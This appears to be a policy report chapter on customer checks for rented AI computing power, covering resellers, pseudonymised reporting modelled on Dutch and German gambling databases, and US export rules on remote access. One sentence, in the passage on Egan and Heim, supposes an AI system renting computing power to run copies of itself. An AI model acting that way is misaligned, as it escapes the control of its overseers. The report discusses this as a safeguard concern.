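A nominee holds shares or a directorship in her own name for somebody else. A lawyer might do this for a client who is buying land and doesn't want the neighbours to raise their prices. Her passport is genuine, she is the registered shareholder, and she has broken no law. Even a thorough check of her identity won't reveal the client unless the firm asks whether she is acting for someone else. The EU regulation requires nominees to disclose whom they represent, but a dishonest nominee can still lie.

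A reseller of computing power is a more common go-between. It rents chips in bulk, adds software or support, and rents them to its own customers. The provider can easily identify the reseller, its owners and its ultimate parent and still not know who is using the chips.

Banks have a similar problem when they hold accounts for other banks. FATF does not expect a bank to check every customer of a foreign bank it serves, but the bank has to judge whether the foreign bank carries out its own checks properly. This works tolerably well because the foreign bank has a supervisor and can lose its licence. A reseller of computing power usually has neither a supervisor nor a licence, so the provider can rely on the reseller's promise to check its customers only as far as the contract between them is enforceable.

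The provider's contract could require the reseller to name its large customers. A reseller that rents 5,000 chips and must name anyone using 500 or more at once would have at most ten such customers at a time, so the burden is small. But a customer could stay below the limit by renting 400 chips from each of several resellers, as with deposits spread over several banks.

Resellers have a legitimate reason to resist naming their customers to the provider, since their customer list is often their most valuable asset and the provider may compete with them for the same customers. They could keep the names themselves and hand them over only on request, as regulated firms in the EU may do when one relies on another's checks. That is good enough for tracing misuse afterwards, but it doesn't help the provider refuse a customer, because the provider learns the name only when it already has a reason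 to ask.

### A university laboratory with a foreign sponsor

Suppose a century-old university wants to rent 2,000 chips for one of its laboratories, and a foreign company is paying. The university's identity takes minutes to confirm. The ownership test identifies no one, because a university has no shareholders, and the control test identifies only the university's president, who does not know about the project, so neither test reveals the company that is paying. US banking rules would not require any further checks, because for most non-profit corporations they require only a control person to be identified.

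Measuring the sponsor's influence by its share of the customer's budget doesn't work well either, because the share depends on whether the university or the laboratory counts as the customer. If the company gives the laboratory $4 million a year, that equals 0.4% of the university's $1 billion in annual spending but 80% of the laboratory's $5 million. A 25% threshold would clear the sponsor on the first figure and flag it on the second.

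The terms of the research contract are a better guide. If the professor chooses the experiments, her own staff run them and the laboratory publishes everything, the provider can reasonably treat the university as the customer, because the sponsor gets only what any reader gets. If the sponsor's engineers have logins as visiting researchers, or the contract gives the company the trained model and allows it to block publication, the company is using the chips through the university. The provider should check the company as thoroughly as if the company had placed the order itself.

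Many contracts fall somewhere between the two. A sponsor might have 60 days to review a paper before publication and first refusal on a licence, which are ordinary terms meant to protect patents. A 60-day lead seldom matters much for a drug or an engine part, but a sponsor could be running its own copy of a trained model on the first day. The provider therefore has more reason to ask who receives the model file than who reads the draft.

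The provider can get some of this from public records. US universities that take part in federal student aid must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. They report only twice a year, so a new agreement may not show up for months. The provider has to ask the university for the rest. Most universities would refuse to hand over a confidential contract, but their research offices could certify in writing who has logins, who receives the model and whether the sponsor can stop publication. A false statement puts the whole university's access at risk, so the office has a stronger reason to be truthful than a shell company would.

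## Reporting customers to a supervisor under pseudonyms

A supervisor has to combine records from different firms to catch a customer who spreads deposits among them. If those records included names, the supervisor would also hold a file on hundreds of thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Pseudonymising the records is a compromise that replaces names with codes, which only someone with extra information can link back to a person.

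### One customer's deposits in four forms

Suppose Pieter deposits €400 with an online casino on 3 March and again on 10 March. The casino could report this in several ways.

| Form | What the supervisor receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised | Customer 7F3K deposited €400 on 3 March and €400 on 10 March | That one person made both deposits, and his name if the casino reveals it |
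| Anonymous | Somebody deposited €400 on 3 March; somebody deposited €400 on 10 March | The amounts and dates, but not whether it was the same person |
| Encrypted | Unreadable characters | Nothing without the key, and everything with it, including his name |
| Aggregate | Customers deposited €2.1 million in March | Only the total |

Deleting the names does not make data anonymous, because nobody, including the casino, should have a realistic way to trace a record to a player. Dutch law lets addiction researchers ask gambling operators for anonymised data, so they cannot follow a player from one operator to another. Pseudonymisation can be confused with encrypting the whole record because a firm may create a pseudonym by encrypting an identity number. But a pseudonymised record hides only the identity and leaves the deposits readable, so the supervisor can look for patterns without knowing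 whose they are.

The casino uses the code 7F3K every time it reports Pieter, and keeps the link between the code and his name in a separate system. The supervisor's software searches for warning signs, such as repeated deposits just below a threshold. If 7F3K looks suspicious, the supervisor asks the casino for the name under a legal procedure that requires the supervisor to give a reason. The names of the other customers never leave the casino. This protects them only if the supervisor cannot work out their names by itself.

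### Why a plain hash gives the name away

The casino could pick codes at random and keep a list of which customer each one belongs to. That is safe as long as nobody steals the list. But a second casino would pick a different code for Pieter, and the supervisor could not tell that both were reporting the same man. To get matching codes, the casinos have to calculate them from something that is the same everywhere, such as his national identity number.

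A hash function, the one-way calculation used in selective disclosure, always produces the same code for the same identity number, but an attacker can find the number behind a code by trying every possible value, as with birth dates. A nine-digit number has only one billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in about a second. A table listing every number beside its code, at 4 bytes for the number and 32 for the code, takes up 36 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

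In 2014 New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips in which plain hashes replaced the cab and driver numbers. A software engineer noticed that only a little over 20 million numbers were possible and reversed the hashes within hours.

Selective disclosure avoids this by adding a fresh random number to each fact, but doing that here would give Pieter a new code in every report. A deliberately slow hash function only delays the attacker. If each calculation takes a tenth of a second, a billion of them take about three years on one processor core but little more than a day on 1,000 cores.

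A secret key works better. The casinos mix the same long random number into every calculation, and an attacker who does not know it cannot build the table. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need some ten trillion years to try them all. But anyone who has the key can still build the table in a second, so the codes hide nothing from a supervisor who has it, and if every casino has it, one careless or dishonest casino can expose the customers of all the others.

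A trusted third party can hold the key instead. It receives identity numbers and returns codes but never sees the deposits, while the supervisor sees the deposits and codes but never the identity numbers. Only the casino, or the third party and the supervisor together, can then identify Pieter. The arrangement fails if the two share their records, so it is safer when they answer to different authorities. The third party can also change the key every year, which limits the damage if the key is stolen, but the supervisor can then no longer follow a customer from one year to the next.

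### Gambling records in the Netherlands and Germany

Supervisors in several countries already receive customer records with codes in place of names. The systems differ in whether a customer has the same code at every firm and in who can match the code to a name.

| System | Same customer, same code at every firm? | Who can name the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch gambling control database | No | The operator, when the regulator asks |
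| German deposit-limit file | Yes | Each operator, for its own players |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Yes | The broker, for most people since February 2025 |
| Hong Kong investor identification | No, but the identity documents behind the codes match | The securities regulator, through a central file |

When the Netherlands opened its online gambling market in October 2021, it required every operator to build and run a control database, from which the gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, collects files. Kansspelautoriteit's *Specifications for the remote gambling data safe (the CDB)* (2023) requires operators to file new data within 30 minutes of extracting it and to keep it for at least 12 months. Neither the operator nor the regulator can alter a record once it is in the database. The records include the player's balance, deposits, total stakes and winnings per session, and the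 operator's rating of the player's addiction risk, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Data model for the CDB* (2023). Operators must replace bank account numbers with codes.

Each operator chooses its own method for making the codes, and an independent auditor reviews the method. The regulator should not be able to link or reverse the codes. When the regulator needs a name, for instance in a fraud investigation, it sends the operator a request, normally in writing, with the reason and the length of time it will keep the data. The operator has up to four weeks to answer.

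The records also contain each player's full date of birth, which weakens the protection. In the second half of 2025, players used about 1.38 million accounts a month at some 27 operators, or roughly 51,000 per operator. Adults aged 18 to 80 have about 22,600 possible birth dates, so an average operator has two or three players for each date. An employee of the regulator who knew a neighbour's birthday and where he gambled could probably pick out the neighbour's record with one more fact, such as the day of a big win.

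Bad data has been the more visible failure. According to an enforcement decision by Kansspelautoriteit (2023), Holland Casino filed incorrect records from the start of its licence, beginning with the limits that players had set for themselves. The company's subcontractor said it could not find the errors because it could not see what Holland Casino had put in the database. When Holland Casino asked for examples, the regulator answered that an operator should be able to find such errors itself. Errors in gaming sessions and transactions followed, and in 2023 the regulator gave the company six weeks to comply. A supervisor can fairly easily spot a record in the wrong format, but a wrong amount in the right format is much harder to spot because the supervisor does not know which player to ask.

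The codes do not match across operators, so the Kansspelautoriteit can count accounts but not people. It estimates the number of players from a commercial panel of about 6,000 people whose devices record the sites they visit. Only some 300 of them gamble online. Its *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026) puts the number of players at about 500,000 a month in late 2025, down from 540,000 half a year earlier, while the number of accounts rose from 1.29 million. The regulator suspects that some players are opening extra accounts to get round limits that apply to each account. The fall in players could be chance, since it amounts to perhaps 20 people in the panel, but the rise in accounts comes from the operators' records.

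The Dutch government wants a deposit limit that covers all gambling operators. Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen's *Contouren voor overkoepelende speellimieten* (2025), a policy outline from the justice ministry, compares limits on deposits, losses, stakes and time. It favours deposit limits partly because they require registering far fewer transactions, which makes the system simpler and less intrusive. The Kansspelautoriteit would run the central register, according to Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Kansspelen* (2026), a June letter to parliament. Players could exceed the limit only after a check of their finances by someone with no stake in the result. The Netherlands already matches individuals across operators to enforce its national exclusion register, which lists more than 100,000 people whom operators must refuse.

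Germany has had a shared deposit limit for several years. The limit is €1,000 a month across all online licences, according to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026). LUGAS, the system that enforces it, keeps a limit file with the player's pseudonym, the date and amount of each deposit, and the total. Buchholz (2022), in a presentation at the University of Hohenheim, says the system deletes everything except the pseudonym after a month. The file does not show which games a player chose or whether he won, and the authorities cannot get access to his entries just by demanding it. A separate activity file shows whether a player is logged in, to stop him from playing at two sites at once.

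A gambler who deposits €650 a month at each of four Dutch sites stays below the €700 at which an operator must check that he can afford the deposits, and he appears in the control databases as four people. In Germany, his second €650 deposit would bring his total to €1,300, and the operator would have to refuse it.

The small size of the German limit file is a poor guide to how much the state can learn from the whole system, because operators also keep detailed logs on what the authorities call safe servers. *Länderübergreifendes Glücksspielaufsichtssystem (LUGAS)* (2022), the technical guideline for these logs, covers a player's registration, later changes to his details and his account status. In July 2026 the German authority announced that it would expand LUGAS further.

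### Share traders in the United States and Hong Kong

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators needed almost five months to explain why, because no single record showed all the orders. In July 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the US securities markets, ordered the exchanges to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records orders, changes, cancellations and trades in US shares and options, with a code for the customer behind each order.

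The code is derived from the customer's nine-digit social security number. The broker transforms the number before sending it, and a separate part of the system transforms the result again. All brokers use the same first transformation, so a person who trades through three of them has one code. Because thousands of firms can perform that first transformation, on its own it would offer little more protection than a plain hash, so the secrecy has to come from the second transformation.

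For years the system held identifying details along with the codes. In 2020 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting social security numbers and full birth dates, but they still had to report names, addresses and years of birth. The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) ended that requirement in February 2025. After a breach, criminals could have used these details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts, according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025). Brokers still send the transformed numbers, along with identifiers for large traders and companies, as the law firm Katten explains in *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information in CAT Reporting*. In March 2025 the SEC published a proposal from the exchanges to write the change into the plan that governs the system.

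The relief covers people whom brokers report under a transformed social security or taxpayer number. A foreign investor may have neither, leaving the broker little besides a name and birth year to tell customers apart. Pseudonyms that match across firms depend on an identity number that almost everyone has.

An investigator who finds a suspicious code now has to ask the broker whose it is, as investigators did before the audit trail existed. This takes longer, but investigators can still search the whole market because the codes still match. The SEC gave up fairly little supervision and greatly reduced what a thief could steal.

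Hong Kong's regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, has more direct access to names. Since March 2023 brokers have given each client a number and attached it to every order on the exchange. They send the client's name and identity document details to a central file that the exchange operates and the regulator can consult. Each broker uses its own numbers, so the regulator links a client's accounts at different brokers through the identity document. It therefore prescribes which document brokers must record when a client has several. The numbers keep names from the people and systems that handle orders, but not from the regulator. An investor who refuses to consent to this data sharing can sell shares he already owns but cannot buy more.

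### When a code counts as personal data

European data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, but not to truly anonymous data. Whether the law applies to a code therefore depends on which kind of data the code is. The EU Court of Justice considered this question in September 2025, in a case that began with a bank's failure.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution in June 2017, then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB replaced the names on some of the comments with random codes that only it could link back to the names, and passed those comments to the consultancy Deloitte.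 Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed, but a lower court annulled his decision.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). It held that a personal opinion relates to the person who wrote it, without any need to study its content or effect. It also accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data in the hands of a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. But the SRB knew who had written the comments when it collected them, and its duty to inform those people depended on its own position at that time, whether or not Deloitte could have identified them.

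The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies, defines the terms identically. So a casino that sends coded records to a regulator still has to tell its customers that it does so. Whether the regulator also holds personal data depends on how it could get the names. The Court ruled in 2016 that an internet address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means to identify the user. A regulator that can order a gambling operator to name a player seems to be in the same position, and the Kansspelautoriteit accepts that the GDPR applies to the Dutch databases. A university that received the same file, with no right to ask for names, would have a better argument that the law did not apply to it, though the full birth dates in the file would weaken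 that argument.

These rules protect individuals, so a code that stands for a corporate customer of a compute provider would largely fall outside the GDPR. The customer would have to rely on its contract and on trade secrecy law.

### What a compute provider could report

Heim and colleagues argue that a compute provider can identify the type of workload a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much computing the workload has used, without reading the customer's code or data. They say the provider can do this mostly with information it already collects for billing and for running its machines.

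Hardware activity gives clues to the type of workload. Training a large model usually keeps a big block of closely connected chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with constant traffic between them. Inference tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity, and each request needs only a few chips. A customer who wanted to disguise a job would try to blur these patterns, and Heim and colleagues say that making the classification robust against evasion is still an unsolved problem. They also say that a provider cannot check finer details, such as what data a model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. With more research, confidential computing might let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

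A pseudonymous report on a compute customer could therefore be limited to a code, the dates, the number of chips, the chip-hours, the maximum FLOP these allow and the likely type of work. That is less than the Dutch regulator receives about an ordinary gambler. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with airlines, which check passengers' identities for the state, and with phone companies, which in some countries must keep records of their customers' activity for a set time. Pseudonymous reports would reveal less than either, because the supervisor would not learn who the customer was unless it had a reason to ask.

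### One training run across three providers

Suppose a supervisor wants to know about any customer that could be training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company called Kestrel rents 5,000 chips from each of three providers for 100 days. Each chip performs up to 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so each provider supplies 12 million chip-hours, or at most 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Together they supply up to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

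If providers report only the customers that pass 10^26 on their own machines, nobody reports Kestrel. The supervisor can lower the threshold to 10^25 so that all three providers have to report it. But if each provider uses its own codes, the supervisor receives A-114, 902 and QX7 and cannot tell from the codes that they are the same company. If each provider reports 20 customers of about this size, there are 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, ways to choose one from each. Matching start dates would narrow the list, although many customers start when new chips become available.

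With a shared code, all three reports arrive under K-58 and the supervisor's software adds them up. To stay below the reporting threshold everywhere, Kestrel would have to spread the work over at least 13 providers. This would be slow and expensive because chips training one model constantly exchange data and work best side by side.

The total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run. Kestrel might be training three smaller models, or using some of the chips to answer its own customers' questions. The workload type helps to distinguish these cases. Although the total does not prove that a single large run took place, it gives the supervisor a good reason to ask one of the providers for the customer's name and then to ask Kestrel what it is doing.

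Delays can defeat the purpose of pseudonymous reporting. At 15,000 chips, Kestrel passes 10^26 FLOP on day 78. If providers report every 30 days, the supervisor finds out on day 90. If it then needs four weeks to get a name, the maximum in the Dutch gambling system, it learns who K-58 is on day 118, more than two weeks after the run ends. With weekly reports and three days to get the name, it would know by day 87.

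If the shared code were a plain hash of the company registration number, an outsider could reverse it by hashing the public company register. The providers would need to add a secret key, preferably held by a third party that sees the company numbers but not the computing use. If Kestrel signed each contract through a different subsidiary, and the code identified the subsidiary, the supervisor would again receive three codes for one customer. A code for the ultimate parent would solve this if each provider traced the ownership correctly, but a mistake by one provider would be enough to hide a third of the computing.

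Resellers cause both missed customers and false alarms. If Kestrel buys from a reseller, the provider reports Kestrel's computing under the reseller's code. The reseller may also exceed 10^26 FLOP with 300 small customers, none of whom is doing anything unusual. The supervisor would have to require resellers to report as well, using the same codes.

### Re-identification, leaks and new uses

A detailed record can identify a person even if the pseudonym can't be decoded. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with the names removed. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Records of share trades or bets may well be as distinctive. The German approach of storing little and deleting it after a month protects people better than any improvement to the pseudonyms, but it leaves no records for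 an investigator who needs to look back two years.

Compute customers are exposed for a different reason, which is that there are so few large ones. At the price of $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, Kestrel's 36 million chip-hours cost $90 million. Not many companies can spend that in 100 days, and some of them announce it. An official who follows the industry could probably guess who K-58 is. Pseudonyms would therefore give the least protection to the largest customers, which the supervisor most wants to see, and more to the hundreds of medium-sized customers that a lower reporting threshold brings in.

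A central file is also an attractive target for hackers. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its system for company filings the year before and might have traded on what they found. A stolen file of coded compute records could show competitors when a company had started a large training run and how much computing power it was using. If the key leaked as well, the thief could identify every customer in the old records, and changing the key would protect only new ones.

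Codes cannot stop a government from finding new uses for the data, a problem often called mission creep. The Dutch gambling regulator uses the control databases both to protect players and to combat money laundering, while the tax authority has separate access to its own set of data. Hong Kong first used investor codes for trading between Hong Kong and mainland China, then extended them to its own market. In the United States, investors sued the SEC in 2024, arguing that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion is an unconstitutional search. Removing investors' names answers only part of that complaint, because the government still collects the trades and can find out whose they are.

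Some of these extensions were sensible, and the Dutch at least keep each authority's data apart. But a register of large training runs would be useful for enforcing export controls, collecting tax, and watching companies that a government dislikes. Encryption would not prevent these uses, because officials would get the names by asking for them. Protection would depend on a law limiting the purposes for which they can request names, and on a log of requests that someone outside the supervisor can inspect. A later parliament could amend that law without any change to the software.

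## Customer checks for rented computing power

No government seems to collect reports that would expose Kestrel's training run. The law on rented computing power comes mostly from American export controls, which govern who may have a chip and for years did not restrict renting one. On 19 November 2026, the United States began restricting large rentals by companies from China, Macau and 21 other countries.

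### Checking only the largest customers

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed checking only the very few customers whose total computing use exceeded a threshold, measured in FLOP. They suggested setting it near the amount OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, the leading model at the time, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By an estimate they cite, training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so a customer above the threshold could afford to comply with the checks.

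A provider could apply this threshold using its own billing records. Some customers buy more computing as they go, so the provider would have to track their running total and begin its checks before they reach the threshold. A customer running 2,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second would reach it after 116 days at the earliest. If the checks take two weeks, the provider would need to start them by about day 100.

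The provider would collect much of what a bank collects from a company: proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors, senior managers and beneficial owners. It would also record each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number, and compare the details with official registers. Egan and Heim expected customers to have this information ready, since their banks already ask for it. Customers would also state what the computing power was for and whether they would rent it out to anyone else. The provider would watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer who said it would only run a finished model.

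The provider would report only customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest including companies on US sanctions lists or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Other warning signs are a board with strong ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, and an order far bigger than a leading model would need. Another is an unclear source of capital, and the provider might cut off a customer who can't explain it. This is closer to a source-of-funds check than anything in the American rules that followed.

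They also give an unusual reason for checking that a customer is a real legal entity. An AI system might one day try to rent computing power for its own use, such as running copies of itself, and it would have no incorporation papers.

Some of the warning signs are very broad. Egan and Heim would count a manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, which would flag many innocent scientists. The threshold also misses small models that are dangerous in a narrow field, such as some that help design toxic molecules. Egan and Heim accept this because a threshold low enough to catch those models would cover far too many customers. They want the government to revise the threshold regularly, since better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing.

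They opposed a ban on Chinese customers because it would push those customers towards suppliers the United States cannot monitor. They would have required a licence only for organisations on the Entity List, and only above the threshold.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal set no minimum rental size. It covered every American company that rents out servers, storage or similar infrastructure, because it grew out of the 2021 order against foreign hackers, who may need only one cheap server. A web designer in Peru renting a server for $5 a month would have gone through the same identity check as a laboratory renting 10,000 chips.

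Each provider would have had to run a written customer identification programme, like a bank's, and ensure that its foreign resellers did the same. It would have had to check whether each customer was foreign and, if so, record their name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, then verify their identity. Companies would have had to name their beneficial owners. The provider would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed and certify its programme to the department every year. The department could also have barred or restricted accounts from a particular country or person.

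Separately, a provider would have had to report a foreign customer's transaction if it could lead to the training of a large AI model that someone might use for cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later rules.

Public comments closed in April 2024, and the department seems never to have issued a final version. The duty to report AI training was based on an October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification programme was based on the 2021 order, which he issued at the end of his first term, so a future administration could probably revive the programme without the reporting duty.

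### Country tiers that never took effect

A year later, the Commerce Department tried sorting countries into groups. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before the change of president. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule also added a control on the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

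Eighteen close allies could receive chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed largely shut out. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, each had a cap of about 790 million TPP up to 2027. That is roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each.

A trusted company could apply for an access tier that let it build data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. According to the copy of the federal regulations on CustomsMobile, the company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia.

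A Swiss hospital would have drawn on the same kind of national quota as a front company in Dubai. But a quota still works when identity checks fail, because a shell company that passes them can get no more chips than the quota has left.

Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. The text stayed in the regulations, without effect, until November 2026.

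### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

Since November 2023, American law has required suppliers to get a licence before sending the most advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is in another country. BIS repeated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). However, renting the same chips from a data centre outside China appeared to be legal.

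Many Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a panel discussion from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed a lot of it to Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the rule that followed. Smugglers also moved chips into China, which checks on renters would not prevent.

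In January 2026 the government loosened the ban on sales and made customer checks a condition. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets the bureau consider exports of Nvidia H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and a seller may send China no more than half the volume it has sold to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that if the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must give BIS lists of the intended remote users.

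Customer checks by a Chinese data centre are weak because the data centre has little reason to turn away a customer the US government objects to, and American officials can inspect it only with the Chinese government's cooperation. A list of the data centre's users is more useful than its promise to screen them, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can compare the names with its own information before it grants the export licence.

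### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers rented computing power. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre that it knows will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban such rentals outright.

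The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the TPP of all the chips added together. The supplier may use any combination of chips that reaches it.

The duty continues after the chips are shipped. A data centre in Malaysia might import chips to serve local banks and two years later rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved, and whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

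**Linked data centres.** A customer can reach the 12 million TPP threshold by combining computing power from several linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If a customer rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in a linked data centre in Jakarta, each site is below the threshold, but the total is 12.6 million TPP. Operators are beginning to connect buildings and even regions into single clusters, partly because one site can't get enough power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026).

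Large cloud companies routinely copy data and shift work between their sites, so much of an ordinary cloud could count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The rule does not add up rentals from unrelated operators, so it has the same gap as gambling limits that apply separately at each site.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each restricted company separately or to all of them combined. In the rule's introduction, BIS refers to supplying "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, they use 15.8 million TPP in total. That passes the threshold if their use is combined, but each start-up is far below it if counted separately. WilmerHale describes a count of what all the restricted companies receive, so a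 cautious operator would add them together.

Law firms disagree about which customers the rule covers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes entities located in a listed country, or owned or controlled by people there. BIS's wording is narrower, because it bases the licence requirement on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A French car maker's factory in Shanghai would need a licence under Jones Day's description but not under BIS's.

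The wider description may come from the rule's separate duty to investigate. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. BIS sets no minimum share in that passage, whereas banks usually look for owners of 25% or more. If a Chinese fund owns 5% of a German start-up, the data centre should therefore record it, but that stake alone does not mean the start-up needs a licence.

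Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, suppliers should also obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag that it must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the law will presume such a supplier knows of a prohibited use.

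The two accounts have the same practical result, since a supplier with an unanswered question should not ship the chips. Similarly, a bank must refuse an account when it cannot complete its checks, but here the questions come from a hardware seller two or three steps from the customer. The method could still work, because a data centre that wants next year's chips has a strong reason to answer.

Data centres that already provided a significant volume of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Under a 1995 executive order, the agencies have up to 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026)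 says that BIS has left open important questions about which existing arrangements qualify. According to WilmerHale, BIS does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift.

The exporter needs no licence if it reports the arrangement to BIS and the data centre provides the computing only for a "commercial recommender system". Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, like those used by online shops and social media, and it must have no other purpose. A tool that also writes product descriptions would not qualify, because BIS excludes any system that generates content.

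BIS reasons that recommender systems pose less of a threat to national security, but the chips that run them can also train a chatbot, so for this exception a customer's description of its work matters more than its identity. A provider would be suspicious of a steady, weeks-long training run by a customer that claims to be ranking videos. But recommender systems need regular training too, so the provider may be unable to tell a large recommender from a small language model.

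The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a licence if the supplier reports its shipments every month. BIS's summary lists only these five countries, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties.

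### How much computing 12 million TPP provides

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of about 750, which differs only because of rounding.

The conversion to FLOP doesn't depend on the chip. On 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Ninety days have about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the rental price assumed earlier, $2.50 per chip-hour, renting the chips for that long costs about $4.1 million.

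| Total computing | Where the figure matters | Time needed with 12 million TPP at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Result of the calculation above | 90 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more poses systemic risk | About 13 months |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Outside estimate for GPT-4, and so roughly Egan and Heim's starting point | About 2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law on frontier models applies to larger training runs | About 10½ years |

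A customer just over the export threshold would thus need a decade to train a model that California regulates. The laws in the table try to pick out unusually powerful models, while BIS wants to limit what rival countries can do with American chips, including running models that someone else has trained. Even so, WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power without a licence. A cluster of 760 chips is still large enough for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on a chip with nearly the same computing speed as the H100. A cluster of 760 would need about five months to do the same run.

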